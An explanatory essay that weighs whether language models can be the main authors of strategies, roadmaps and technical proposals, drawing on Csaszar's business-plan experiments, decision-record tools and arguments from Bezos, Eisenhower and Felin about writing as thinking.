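# Can Language Models Be the Main Authors of Plans, Roadmaps and Technical Proposals?

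## Decision documents and what it means to write one

A decision document commits an organisation to a course of action. Common kinds are strategies, roadmaps, product requirements documents and technical proposals. Companies, public bodies and open-source projects write them before they spend money or engineers' time, and people return to them later to find out why things are as they are. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, can now produce a fluent one in minutes. People disagree about whether a model can also be its main author, partly because the word "author" covers several jobs.

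Decision documents differ from other office writing because they involve a commitment to act. *The Structure of "Unstructured" Decision Processes* (Mintzberg, Raisinghani and Théoret, 1976), a study of 25 such processes, defined a decision as "a specific commitment to action", usually a commitment of resources (passage reproduced on the blog Value Investing World, 2007). A market survey or a set of minutes may inform a decision, but it doesn't require anyone to act.

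### What the documents are for

A strategy sets out a choice about how to meet some difficulty. John Kay's column *Avoiding fluff is surest route to success* summarises strategy scholar Richard Rumelt's view that a strategy consists of a diagnosis of the situation, an overall guiding policy and a set of coherent actions. The guiding policy is not a strategy until someone turns it into specific actions. Kay's example of a failed strategy is the ambition to become the preferred provider of widgets by exceeding customers' expectations, which is not a choice because it rules nothing out.

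Technical proposals work on the same principle at a smaller scale. Industrial Empathy's *Design Docs at Google* describes the proposals that Google's engineers write before they start coding. Each one lists goals and "non-goals", which are reasonable goals the team has decided not to pursue. It then compares the proposed design with the alternatives and explains the trade-offs of each. If a draft contains neither alternatives nor trade-offs, the engineers would probably have done better to write the program straight away.

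Other documents mainly help people coordinate their work. The British government's guidance *Developing a roadmap* describes a roadmap as a plan of the stages a team expects its product or service to go through. Neighbouring teams can use it to see what the team is and isn't doing, and the people who control the budget can see when to expect results. Organisations need roadmaps more as they grow. According to Mind the Product's *Experiments in roadmapping at GOV.UK*, the team behind GOV.UK, the government's website, did without one while it was a handful of small, independent groups. By the site's second year, the groups depended on one another and hundreds of government bodies depended on the site, so the team decided it needed a roadmap.

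A product requirements document is shorter and sets out the problem, the goals, the limits of the work and the open questions. Atomic Object's *Build Alignment Using a Product Requirements Document* describes using one for a feature with no visual interface. Without something concrete to point to, colleagues can think they agree and discover that they disagree only after they have built the wrong thing.

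In Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011), Michael Nygard proposed the architecture decision record, a file of one or two pages that explains the reasons for a single technical choice. Each record gives the context, the decision, its status and its consequences, good and bad. Nygard argued that newcomers who cannot learn why the team made a past choice can only accept or reverse it blindly, and that a team that has accepted too much blindly becomes afraid to change anything. *Architecture Decision Record* (2026) adds that writing the record may be worth even more than having it, because writing brings out differences of opinion while the group can still discuss them.

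People also use documents to win consent, sometimes under formal rules. The Python programming language changes through written proposals, under a procedure first set out in *PEP Purpose and Guidelines* (Warsaw, Hylton and colleagues, 2000). The author champions the idea, collects objections and tries to build a consensus, and an elected Steering Council accepts or rejects the result. The proposal also records rejected ideas and the reasons for rejecting them, so that nobody has to argue them again. Companies tend to be less orderly. Spee and Jarzabkowski (2011), in *Strategic planning as communicative process*, followed one organisation through a planning round and found that people repeatedly discussed and amended the draft until their readings of it converged on an agreed plan. *Textual objects and strategizing* (2016) argues that such documents, once finished, make some courses of action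 legitimate and limit what everyone, including the people who wrote them, can do later.

Some uses of decision documents have little to do with deciding well. *In search of rationality* (Johnson, Langley and colleagues, 2007) describes three organisations that used formal analysis to inform and communicate, but also to direct and control people and for symbolic purposes. The essay *Design docs considered harmful* argues that companies write long design documents to obtain sign-off and to have something to blame if the project goes wrong, and it cites as proof that nobody updates them once coding starts. Industrial Empathy concedes that engineers are bad at updating documents, but reports that Google engineers who meet an unfamiliar system often begin by asking for its design document, so even outdated documents get read. *Design docs considered harmful* recommends a single page that states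 the problem, the main concepts and the choices that will be hard to undo. Somebody still has to frame the problem and make those choices, but the shorter format removes most of the prose, which is the part a language model supplies most easily.

### Five acts of authorship

Writing a decision document involves five separable acts: framing the problem, generating options, choosing among them and accepting the trade-off, wording the text, and vouching for it. Framing the problem means stating what is wrong and what a good outcome would look like. Vouching for the document means putting a name to it, answering questions about it and taking the blame if it turns out badly. The primary author is whoever frames the problem, picks the options and makes the trade-off, regardless of who words the text.

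Most of the dispute concerns the choosing, because choosing so often calls for judgement. Judgement here means choosing between options when goals conflict, facts are missing and no test will soon show who was right. Deciding whether to rebuild a database takes judgement, but finding out which of two queries runs faster does not, because an engineer can quickly time them both.

Organisations divided the five acts among people long before language models existed. A speechwriter writes the words and a minister takes responsibility for them. In Python's procedure, the champion frames and words the proposal, and the Steering Council chooses. Under the British government's *Architectural Decision Record Framework* (2025), staff consult the people affected, write the record and submit it to someone more senior the further the decision reaches. This ranges from a team lead up to a council of chief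 technology officers.

A model can take over one part of the work and leave the rest to people. *GADR* (Da Silva and Gama, 2026) describes a system that does little besides the wording. People argue out a software design in a meeting, and the system takes the transcript, extracts what they decided, criticises and revises its own list, and drafts a decision record for each item. The developer at Atomic Object had a model do somewhat more. He or she supplied the problem, the audience and the constraints, and asked for several versions with different structures. The model produced three. The team read them together, kept one for talking to stakeholders and another for its own work, and dropped the third. The model had generated options as well as wording, but the options were for how to structure the document, not for what the product should do.

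Krijgsman, Maillette de Buy Wenniger and Maathuis (2026), in *Capturing Design Intent Before The Code*, made the division a design rule. Their system, Sdlicit, turns a client's loose brief into a formal statement of work, then guides an engineer through the decision records field by field, challenging assumptions. The engineer makes or at least confirms each decision, and must state the intention behind it and defend it before any coding begins.

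A manager can also hand over only the choice, by giving a model three finished options and asking which to take. The model will name one without having done any of the framing.

Everyday practice is less tidy than these systems. *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI* (Ulloa, Butler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 885 product managers at Microsoft between April and June 2025. Among those with no staff to manage, 73% used AI to draft or refine documents and 35% used it to brainstorm. These figures, which come from models now well over a year old, suggest that managers had handed over wording much faster than the search for ideas. But a model that drafts a document can also end up framing the problem. One respondent had a model turn brainstorming notes into product requirements, and the model also drafted the problem statements and possible solutions. Another, who had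 handed a whole newsletter to AI, said "it's now responsible but I am still accountable". The AI did the writing, but the newsletter went out under the manager's name, so the manager was still vouching for what it said.

### How a model produces such a document

Developers train a language model to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, then train it further to follow instructions. The model acquires general knowledge this way, such as what a technical proposal looks like and which arguments people usually make for and against splitting a large program into smaller ones. Krijgsman and colleagues note that a model's knowledge is frozen at the time of training, and that it can generate statements that sound right but are false.

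Everything else comes from the context, which is all the text the model can read as it writes: instructions, documents, earlier turns of the conversation and search results. The model generates its answer a fragment at a time, and each fragment depends on the context and the fragments before it. A firm's own circumstances can shape the plan only if they are in the context or the model learned them in training, either because the firm is well known or because it trained a model on its own documents.

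One way to get them there is retrieval-augmented generation. Software searches a store of documents for the passages most relevant to the request and pastes them into the context before the model starts. Sdlicit retrieves passages this way from engineering standards and from the current session's documents. Its search misses some of the needed material, scoring 0.744 out of 1 on a measure of how much it retrieved.

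An agent is a model that can use tools repeatedly, so it can search, read what it finds, search again with better terms, and write when it has enough. With access to a company's files, it can find documents that nobody thought to attach and connect documents whose authors never connected them. The second ability matters because the record of a decision can omit earlier decisions it depends on. Sandulu, Mesabah and Vollmer (2026), in *Premise Recovery in Software Design*, collected 1,060 decision records from 36 software repositories. For 60 of the decisions, they looked for premises, meaning earlier decisions whose reversal would force a review of the later one. Of 58 premises, 16 were not mentioned in the later decision's record. For example, one record from a GOV.UK program describes storing every edition of a document in the program's own database, but doesn't mention the earlier decision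 to keep a local data store, on which this depends.

In such a case, both decisions are on file and only the link between them is missing, which models can often supply. Sandulu and colleagues gave Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, the later record and a list of earlier ones with short extracts. Eleven of the premises had titles that shared few words with the later record. The model found 8.3 of those on average over three runs, while a simple word-matching program found none. About a third of all the links the model proposed were wrong, so an engineer would have to check them. Two other language models supplied the labels behind these counts, but a human annotator agreed with them on 30 of 32 premises about whether the text mentioned the premise or left it implicit.

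Search can also bring in material that doesn't belong. Da Silva and Gama tried their system on five real meetings. In one, students were designing an online shooting game, and the draft record required the network to support 500 simultaneous connections and more than 5,000 daily users. Nobody in the meeting had mentioned either number, and the system had taken both from a decision record for an unrelated project. Its task was to write up what others had decided, but it did some of the framing itself by changing the stated grounds for the decision. A reader who had missed the meeting would have had no reason to doubt the figures.

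### What nobody wrote down

Tacit knowledge is what people in an organisation know and act on but have not written down. There is usually a good deal of it, and an agent cannot find it by searching files. Krijgsman and colleagues describe how the reasons behind a design end up scattered across conversations, meetings, chat logs and undocumented decisions. Joe Runde, an engineer at IBM, recalls in an experience report for the Agile Alliance that he spent his first two months chasing people by chat, email and phone to find out what his team could and could not build. An agent could have searched the chats and email for him, but it could not have made the phone calls.

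A firm can move this boundary by recording and transcribing its meetings, which turns some tacit knowledge into text. That is much of the appeal of a system like GADR. But people deliberately keep some things off the record, and they don't think other things are worth writing down until someone asks.

An invented example shows how much can turn on this. A firm of 200 people runs a payments service that keeps failing. It can split the service into smaller parts that fail separately, buy a vendor's product, or leave the service as it is and hire engineers to look after it. The files hold incident reports, cost figures, vendors' price lists and a diagram of the system. Four relevant facts are written nowhere:

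- The engineer who understands the service best is about to leave.
- The head of sales has promised a large customer, by phone, that its connection to the service will not change this year.
- A team tried to split the service three years ago, failed, and left no account of why.
- The finance director knows that a budget freeze is coming.

The departure and the failed attempt count against splitting. The promise counts against using a vendor, and the freeze counts against hiring and probably against paying a vendor. Every option has drawbacks, and the firm will not learn for a year or more whether it chose well, so the decision calls for judgement. An agent with access to every file would find none of these four facts, and a plan written without them may recommend something quite different.

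Suppose the head of engineering asks a model to write up her plan to split the service. She is the primary author even if she types only one line, because she framed the problem and made the choice, and the model only put them into words. Suppose instead that she gives the model the same files and asks what the firm should do about payments. The model could produce almost the same document, but this time it decides what the problem is, lists the options, picks one and argues for it. If she signs the result unchanged, her only remaining role is to vouch for it.

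There are three views on which of these arrangements a firm should want. The first is that a model with the relevant facts in its context can be the primary author, and people should concentrate on supplying those facts and checking the result. The second is that a person must be the primary author, because the choice needs judgement and tacit knowledge that a model lacks and because the team needs someone who has thought the plan through. The third is a middle view, that the model should generate options and write the text while a person frames the problem, chooses among the options and vouches for the plan.

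## The case for letting a model write the plan

The argument that a model can be the primary author of a plan has four premises:

- Strategy work consists of three kinds of information processing, called search, representation and aggregation.
- Models can do all three at least as well as a typical manager.
- Managers are inconsistent, biased and short of time.
- Models are cheap and improving, and a firm can supply the private knowledge they lack.

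If all four are true, a firm that insists on a human author pays more for a worse plan. Much of the argument comes from Felipe Csaszar, a professor of strategy at the University of Michigan, and his co-authors.

### Strategy as information processing

*Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) divides strategic thinking into three processes. Search means trying alternatives until one is good enough. Representation means building a simplified model of the firm's problem and using it to work out an answer. Porter's Five Forces, for example, represents an industry by its rivalries, suppliers, buyers, possible entrants and substitutes. Aggregation means combining several people's partial or unreliable judgements into a better one, for instance by a vote. In the payments firm, listing the three options is search, deciding whether the trouble lies in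 the software or the staffing is representation, and weighing the views of engineering, sales and finance is aggregation.

None of these definitions requires a human being. The classification comes from Csaszar and Steinberger's earlier paper, *Organizations as Artificial Intelligences*, which points out that organisation theory took many of its ideas, including heuristics and exploration, from AI research. This may be partly why the definitions suit machines so well.

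Mari Sako objects that this argument leaves out the start of the work, because someone has to decide what the problem is before anyone searches for a solution. Her short essay appears with those of six other scholars in *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a debate in August 2025. An advocate can reply that framing a problem is a kind of representation, and that models make representations easier to change. Managers rarely give up their picture of the business, whereas a model will redescribe a bank as a supermarket or a spa as soon as someone edits its instructions. Sako accepts that a model's search may turn up new problems as well as new solutions, but she holds that a person must still choose among them and that the right choice depends on who is choosing. The remaining disagreement is about whether a model can choose well.

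### The accelerator and the start-up competition

Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim ran two experiments to test the claim that models can do this work. Both used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old, because no other model at the time could take in enough text at once. The results are dated, since today's models are far stronger.

The researchers picked five accepted and five rejected business plans from 309 that entrepreneurs had sent to a European accelerator, a programme that gives start-ups money and mentoring. For each, they gave the model the entrepreneur's description of the problem and had it write the rest, covering the solution, the market and how to reach customers. They also corrected the spelling and grammar in the entrepreneurs' versions. In February 2024, 250 people with investing experience each rated ten plans, without knowing which a model had written.

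On average, the evaluators rated the model's plans slightly higher than the entrepreneurs', by 0.14 standard deviations. They were also five percentage points more likely to recommend accepting the model's plans and three points more likely to say they would invest. The whole gain in the overall rating came from plans the accelerator had rejected. The model's versions scored about the same as the accepted plans. The model's plans did best on writing quality and the execution plan, and no better than the entrepreneurs' on innovation.

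The experiment did not test framing, because the entrepreneurs had already stated the problem. It also did not require the model's plans to be true, whereas a real firm's plan has to work with the staff and money the firm has. The researchers generated some longer versions, to match the originals in length, by asking the model for details about the team, the finances and the execution plan. The model had little besides the problem description to draw on, so it probably made up some of those details.

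In the second experiment, the model scored 138 plans from a business school's start-up competition. Three to five investors had already scored each plan on the same ten criteria. The correlation between the model's average scores and the investors' was 0.52, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. The model's scores accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the investors' scores. The correlation was highest for finances (0.57) and lowest for innovation (0.21).

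On a separate measure of agreement, the model matched the judges' average better (0.51) than individual judges matched one another (0.25). This comparison favors the model, because an average of several people's scores is steadier than one person's and so easier to match. The experiment also compared the model's judgments with investors' opinions rather than with how the companies later performed. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* reports that later studies generally find that performance depends on the setting, the evaluation method and how people and machines share the work.

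### Learning from the past

Teppo Felin, another contributor to Chatterji and colleagues, argues that models cannot do strategy at all. They learn patterns from records of the past, whereas a strategist needs a theory of how the future could be different. He argues that a language model trained on every scientific text available in 1633 would have answered that Galileo was wrong. He also cites a study of venture capitalists who adopted predictive software. They shifted towards start-ups that resembled past successes, and became less likely to back the unusual ventures that turned into rare, very large successes.

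Karim Lakhani replies in the same collection that most innovation recombines existing knowledge, and that even the Wright brothers built on 30 years of other people's research. Csaszar adds that people, too, learn only from past experience. In science, Felin's claim already looks less plausible than when he made it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025) that GPT-5 was showing the first small signs of doing new science, and models have gone much further since.

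Strategy is harder to learn than mathematics in one respect, because nobody can check a strategy the way a mathematician checks a proof. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman notes that the methods for improving a model's reasoning in a specialised field depend on reliable right answers. Past results may supply those answers for routine decisions such as marketing campaigns, but it isn't clear what a right answer would look like for a large and novel decision.

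Whether strategy is information processing is partly a matter of definition, and hardly anyone denies that managers make mistakes, so the later evidence has to settle the remaining premise, that models choose at least as well as managers. Investors' ratings of a plan cannot show whether it would have worked. Forecasts that researchers can compare with outcomes come closer to showing this, such as those in the tournament described in Michigan Ross' *Study Finds AI Outperformed Humans in a Strategic Foresight Tournament*.

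### Noise, bias and lack of time

Advocates want to compare models with managers as they actually are. Lakhani cites a German study in which experienced dentists missed about 49% of cavities and saw cavities in about 31% of the cases that had none. He argues that people don't conclude from this that dentists can't do dentistry, so they shouldn't demand perfection from a model either.

Some human error is noise, meaning that different people, or the same person on different days, judge the same case differently. The judges in the start-up competition agreed only weakly. In Michigan Ross' *What Leaders Need to Know About Strategy in the Age of AI*, Csaszar says that a human reader may be hungry or rushed and may skip parts of a document, whereas a model reads all of it. He also estimates that managers can spend perhaps 5% of their working hours thinking about strategy, while a firm can have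 several models working on it constantly.

Other errors are biases, which push judgements in a consistent direction. Csaszar and colleagues list several that arise in group decisions, where people sugarcoat bad news, promote themselves and worry about how others will judge their ideas. A model has no career to protect, so the researchers recommend it as a devil's advocate. When they asked GPT-4 to argue against a plan for a new business school with a billion-dollar donation, it produced 15 objections, including that a curriculum built around current technology would quickly go out of date. But models tend to shift their answers towards what the user seems to want, which is known as sycophancy, and a model that has not been told to attack a plan may be much less critical.

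Felin rejects the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's advice to "replace humans by algorithms whenever possible". He argues that a firm makes unusual profits by seeing value where others don't, so disagreement among judges may be a good sign. He cites a study in which polarised verdicts were the best predictor of a start-up's success, and averaging the verdicts would erase that signal. Jemielniak, in *The Optimization Trap*, argues that AI can make predictions more accurate and consistent and still make an organisation's decisions less rational. He says this happens because AI succeeds at a narrower task than the organisation needs done, and people mistake that task for the whole job.

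A firm can, however, ask a model for several opinions instead of a single averaged one. In Thriving on Overload's *Felipe Csaszar on AI in strategy, AI evaluations of startups, improving foresight* (2026), Csaszar proposes "a virtual board of directors" with different kinds of expertise. The sociologist James Evans, who distrusts single polished recommendations, reports experiments in which people told true from false information better when they watched AIs argue than when they received one confident answer. This meets Felin's objection only if the simulated directors really differ. If one model plays every part, they may all share its biases, and greater consistency would then only make them repeat the same mistake more reliably.

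### Cheap analysis and private knowledge

Even if a model is no better than a manager, its low price lets a firm do work it otherwise couldn't afford. A human devil's advocate needs days of skilled work, so firms rarely use one, but they could have a model critique every plan. In Texas McCombs' *Need a Business Plan?*, Csaszar's co-author Harsh Ketkar calls the result "McKinsey-in-a-box" and says everyone now has access to high-level strategic advice. The developer of a commercial strategy tool, writing in Strategic Management Explorer, describes an experiment in which AI took about an hour to produce a strategy comparable to one that took a team of MBA students a week. He has a product to sell, but he acknowledges that the approach has limits.

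A model's advice may be worth less if competitors get the same advice. Csaszar and colleagues expected in 2024 that firms would converge on familiar, mediocre strategies if models stopped improving. Csaszar replies that many firms had access to the internet in 1995, but only a few, such as Amazon, saw what they could build with it. He also expects firms to differ in the private data they can give a model. A consultancy, for example, could supply the records of all its past projects. Putting what a firm knows into the model's context also answers the complaint that the model doesn't know the firm.

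In *The Corporate Strategy Function in an AI-First World*, Pidun, Gjerstad and colleagues (2026) suggest that agents spread across a company might summarise tacit knowledge that local teams never recorded, but they give no example of an agent doing this. A survey by Boston Consulting Group, for which they write, found that AI had brought strategy leaders consistent benefits only in market intelligence and research, with no material improvement in judgement-heavy work such as acquisitions. Pidun and colleagues still expect AI to change the whole strategy process, but say that people must lead the decisions on which a company's competitive advantage depends. Boston Consulting Group sells strategy work, so it has a commercial interest in both conclusions.

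*Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) raises a different difficulty. When analysis becomes easy to produce, it matters more who decides what deserves attention and whose objectives the analysis serves. A firm that receives 200 options instead of three still has to pick one. It could have a model narrow them down, but only if it already trusts the model's choices.

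### Unbounding rationality

Csaszar's most ambitious version of the argument starts from bounded rationality, the economist Herbert Simon's account of how people choose with limited knowledge and ability to compute. Strategists have built their tools to fit those limits. Csaszar and colleagues suspect, for example, that Porter's framework has only five forces because managers would struggle with many more.

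Csaszar argues in *Unbounding rationality*, a September 2025 preprint, and again in Chatterji and colleagues, that AI can systematically relax these limits. A computer could represent an industry using far more factors than a person can keep in mind, and search millions of combinations of business model and market. Simulated experts could pool their views without the social friction of a committee.

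Csaszar has in mind a system in which one agent proposes a plan, another criticizes it, a third simulates competitors' reactions and a fourth simulates customers, over many rounds. He dismisses the idea of a chief executive simply asking a chatbot what to do as a caricature. Each agent's judgement may be rough, but chess programs also evaluate positions roughly and make up for it by examining enormous numbers of moves.

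But a chess program learns from games that end in a win or a loss, and Csaszar concedes that strategy has no equally clear signal. Without one, a bigger search could do harm. If the system's evaluator slightly overrates confident plans, a search through a million candidates will tend to find a very confident plan, which may not be a good one. He therefore wants researchers to build tests, including forecasts of real events and expert comparisons of human and machine plans. His case depends on finding more outcomes that people can measure soon and cheaply enough to show whether a choice was good.

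### The AI chief executive

At its extreme, the argument implies that a machine could run a firm. Csaszar, citing Andrew Hodges's 1983 biography of Alan Turing, writes that Turing and Claude Shannon debated in 1943 whether an artificial scientist or an artificial chief executive would be harder to build.

In October 2025, Altman asked what would have to happen for an AI chief executive to run OpenAI much better than he does, which he said "clearly will happen someday". He uses the question to look for obstacles in how the company works. His interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, objected that the public side of a chief executive's job is becoming more important. Altman answered that he could keep that part and leave the decisions to the AI. He expected people to take much longer to trust such a system than engineers would take to build it. But when Cowen asked how OpenAI learns about the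 countries it makes deals with, Altman said that it brings in experts, and that he did not expect GPT-6, then unreleased, to have that kind of intangible knowledge.

In *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the essay introducing the journal issue that contains the debate, Csaszar, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe how a firm might give AI more responsibility in stages. AI would first gather information as an analyst, then propose options as an associate, then make recurring decisions such as price changes within fixed limits as a unit manager, and finally commit the firm to major moves as its chief executive. The researchers expect a firm to hand over more when it can measure the AI's results, contain its mistakes, state what counts as success and hold someone responsible. In share trading, for example, once firms could measure that algorithms performed better, competition pushed them to hand over trading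 decisions, and algorithms now make more than 78% of them, by the 2024 paper's figures.

The payments firm meets few of these conditions. It will choose once and wait a year or more to learn the result, and a split would be hard to reverse. On this account, decisions like this would be among the last that people hand to a model, however well the model reasons.

Csaszar himself does not expect AI to replace strategists in the foreseeable future. In the Michigan Ross interview, he compares AI to a consulting firm that works out three good options and the reasons for each. The manager then thinks hard and decides, because the manager is responsible. This is closer to the middle view than to the view that a model can be the main author.

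## The case for a human author

People who want a person to write the plan make two arguments. The first is that people come to understand a problem by working out a plan on paper, so someone who has a model do it never gains that understanding. The second is that models learn from records of the past, which a good strategy may have to contradict. The arguments often appear together, but if models wrote perfect plans, only the first would hold, because the people in charge still wouldn't have thought the problem through.

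### Writing as a way of thinking

One argument for having a person write the plan is that writing in full sentences forces the writer to decide what matters most and how the parts fit together. On this view, someone who has a model generate the text skips that work and misses the understanding it produces. The organisation needs that understanding as well as the text, because somebody has to defend the plan, carry it out and change it when conditions change.

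Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, defended the premise about full sentences in June 2004, when he banned slide presentations from his senior team's meetings. He wrote in an email, which appears in Business Insider's *A 2004 email from Jeff Bezos explains why Powerpoint presentations aren't allowed*, that a four-page memo is harder to write than 20 pages of slides because its narrative structure "forces better thought". Slides, he argued, let people gloss over ideas and hide which ones matter most. He wanted connected argument, and added that a list of bullet points typed into a word processor would be just as bad as slides. Joining two facts with "because" commits the writer to a link that two bullet points leave open.

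In *To our shareowners*, Amazon's shareholder letter for 2017, Bezos wrote that a great six-page memo probably takes a week or more. Its writers redraft it, show it to colleagues, leave it for a couple of days and edit it again with fresh minds. He blamed many weak memos on people who expected to finish in a day or two. A model finishes in minutes, so by his account it skips most of the work that makes a memo good, unless people spend that time at another stage. Bezos was reporting his own experience and did not compare teams that wrote memos with teams that used slides.

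Dwight Eisenhower, who commanded the Allied invasion of Normandy, made a similar distinction between a document and the work of producing it. According to the Eisenhower Library, he said "Plans are worthless, but planning is everything" in a speech on 14 November 1957. *Quote of the day from Ike* (Chemjobber, 2015) reproduces the story behind the remark. Before the First World War, an American army staff college set its exercises on maps of Alsace-Lorraine and Champagne. Reformers thought this silly and switched to places where the army might fight, such as Gettysburg. About two years later, the army was fighting in Alsace-Lorraine and Champagne. Eisenhower concluded that an emergency never happens the way people planned for it, so they must throw the plans out and start again. He thought only people who had been planning could do that intelligently, because they were "steeped in the character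 of the problem".

The story doesn't fully support its moral, since officers who had trained on the old maps would have known the ground. Eisenhower was also talking about emergencies, whereas a team will build what a technical proposal describes, and a bad choice does damage however much its authors learned while writing. Plans were worth a good deal in the amphibious landings that Eisenhower used to explain what planning is for. There were about 20 in the Second World War, and a force that put to sea and then decided to land would have met confusion and defeat.

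Engineers now cite the argument about writing as a reason not to write documents with language models. In *Don't use AI to write*, the software engineer Paul Bakker (2026) says he uses AI tools all day for coding and research but not to write documents. A generated document usually looks "pretty good", so the person who asked for it makes a few small changes and never finds out whether it contains the most important point. Bakker would rather have three well-considered pages than a 60-page strategy that never addresses the problem. The essay *Don't Let AI Write For You* adds that writing changes the question as well as the answer. A product requirements document answers the question of what to build, and each attempt at an answer makes the writer ask whether that was the right question. If so, a manager who has a model write the document may also let it decide part of how the problem is framed.

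Both essays allow some use of models. Bakker has them sort data before he starts, and when he has a draft he asks them what questions it raises. He doesn't ask for fixes, so that he has to work out the answers himself. Bakker says that models are bad at coming up with new ideas, while *Don't Let AI Write For You* recommends models for this, since a writer who gets one useful idea out of ten can ignore the other nine. Bakker's point about skipped thinking would still hold if models' ideas were excellent.

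Writing the plan herself might help the head of engineering at the payments firm. Before she commits to the claim that customers will notice no change while her team splits the service, she may well call the head of sales to check, and so learn of the promise that appears in no file. A model could easily write the same claim and carry on without checking. It could also list the claim as an assumption to check, but somebody would then have to read the list and call the head of sales.

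### Thinking without writing

Even if the thinking matters, a person doesn't necessarily have to do the writing. People also think by arguing in meetings, sketching on whiteboards and building rough versions. The teams that argued out a design and then had Da Silva and Gama's system write it up had already done the thinking. The head of engineering who decides to split the service and then asks a model for the text has done much the same.

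Bezos's own letter weakens the link between writing a plan and understanding it. He calls memo writing teamwork, and says that someone on the team must be able to write well but "it doesn't have to be you". Amazon traditionally leaves authors' names off its memos. If a manager can let a colleague write the prose and still understand the plan, it isn't obvious why letting a model write it would prevent that understanding.

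A defender of human authorship can answer that writing exposes gaps in an argument. People in a meeting can pass over a gap and leave with different ideas of what they agreed. But a draft from a model also puts the gap on the page, where everyone can see it. The disagreement is really about whether people think as hard when they correct a draft as when they compose one. Bakker expects that they don't, because a fluent draft is easy to accept. That seems plausible, but it needs experimental evidence, and he offers none.

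Another reply is that many decision documents never contained much thought. Bezos concedes that the quality of memos "varies widely" even at Amazon, which took unusual trouble over them. Elsewhere, people write strategies that rule nothing out, and long design documents to get sign-off. The strategy professor Johan Roos (2026), in *When AI writes your strategy, what's left for you?*, describes a boardroom where everyone admires the AI's slides and nobody asks where the reasoning is. Executives who don't ask this about a model's slides probably didn't always ask it about a consultant's. A firm loses little by having a model generate a document that exists only to satisfy a procedure. But that is also a reason to stop writing such documents, and it doesn't justify generating the ones that used to make people think.

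The argument also doesn't establish whose thinking matters. The person who writes a memo learns the most from it, but chief executives have long approved plans that a strategy department or a consultancy wrote for them. Eisenhower cared about the people who would have to respond when the plan failed. In the payments firm, those people are the engineers who will run the service, and they could think the problem through without writing any of the proposal. So the argument is a good reason for a firm to have people frame the problem and weigh the options, but less of a reason to have them write up the result. It also doesn't show that people would choose better than a model.

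### Prediction and theory

In *Theory Is All You Need*, Felin and Holweg (2024) argue that models would make worse choices than people. They are responding to Csaszar and colleagues, who hold that models' training text contains the information needed for strategic decisions, including what consumers want and what competitors do.

Felin and Holweg argue that a model learns which words tend to occur together, so it repeats the claims most common in its training texts. When its output is true, they say, this is only because true statements on the subject happened to outnumber false ones. Felin's example of the model trained on the texts of 1633, which comes from this paper, illustrates the problem. The model would reject Galileo's claim that the Earth circles the Sun. Its training texts might include Copernicus's book of 1543, but this would be vastly outnumbered by centuries of texts that put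 the Earth at the centre, including Ptolemy's, whose geometry predicted the planets' movements very well. The model would be more likely to endorse the astrology of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, which many educated people believed. It could not use word patterns to distinguish a belief that was ahead of its time from one that was false.

Felin and Holweg argue that new knowledge depends on "data-belief asymmetries", which are mismatches between what someone believes and what the available evidence supports. They argue that the most valuable strategies also depend on these mismatches, because those strategies create value that competitors cannot foresee. To be useful, the belief has to lead to a causal theory, an account of what produces what. People can use the theory to decide what to change in the world and predict what should happen if they do, then run experiments that create the missing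 evidence. On this view, a model can extend the data it has but cannot work out which new data would be worth creating.

Felin and Holweg support this view of the human mind by comparing models with children. A child hears roughly 36.5 million words in its first five years. A large model from early 2024 was trained on about 13 trillion tokens, each roughly a word, which would take a person more than 164,000 years to read aloud. Yet children produce sentences unlike any they have heard. Felin and Holweg conclude that people build theories from little evidence, whereas models summarise large amounts of it.

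### The birds and the Wright brothers

Their main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte compared birds that fly with birds that don't, found that none weighing more than 50 pounds could fly, and concluded that humans never would. The physicist Lord Kelvin declined to join an aeronautical society, saying he had "not the slightest molecule of faith" in the idea. Failed attempts seemed to confirm these opinions. The German pioneer Otto Lilienthal died in 1896 while attempting to fly, and Samuel Langley's machine failed in front of an audience nine weeks before the Wright brothers succeeded in 1903. Anyone who matched their beliefs to the evidence, and gave extra weight to eminent scientists, would have thought the Wrights deluded. Wilbur Wright himself wrote to Octave Chanute, another aviation pioneer, in 1900 that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible".

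The Wright brothers also studied birds, but whereas LeConte had looked at weight, they watched how birds position their wings to bank and turn. They also studied records of earlier attempts to find out why each had failed. They concluded that a flying machine had to solve the problems of lift, propulsion and steering. To solve the problem of lift, they built a wind tunnel, measured wings of different shapes, sizes and angles, and found that some of Lilienthal's figures were too high. They used their theory to decide what to measure, and the measurements gave them evidence that LeConte never had.

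Felin and Holweg admit that they chose this case "opportunistically" and that it is hard to tell in advance whether a belief is deluded or merely early. People have this difficulty as much as models do. Lilienthal and Langley also believed in flight but failed, so belief cannot explain why the Wrights succeeded. The Wrights had a better theory and a cheap, safe way to find out which wings worked. The example therefore supports quick tests nearly as well as it supports human authors.

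### Contrarian models and new proofs

Rosco Hunter's *A Review of "Theory Is All You Need" by Felin and Holwig* (April 2024) replies to an early version of the argument. Hunter says that models repeat received opinion largely because developers instruct them to act as helpful assistants. When he asked Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of the time, whether a table is conscious, it answered no. When he told it to be a creative scientist who justifies unexpected phenomena, it suggested that a table might have rudimentary awareness. This example shows less than Hunter wants it to, because a model that will defend any odd belief on request must still find one worth acting on, as Galileo did.

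Hunter's other reply is better. He argues that an experiment is a sequence of actions, much as a text is a sequence of words, so a model that can learn to predict the next word may also learn to predict the next useful action. He grants that a model must be able to act on its surroundings to create knowledge about them, but this matters less now that agents can run programs, read the results and try again. He also expected models to learn logic as they got larger, just as they had earlier learned grammar.

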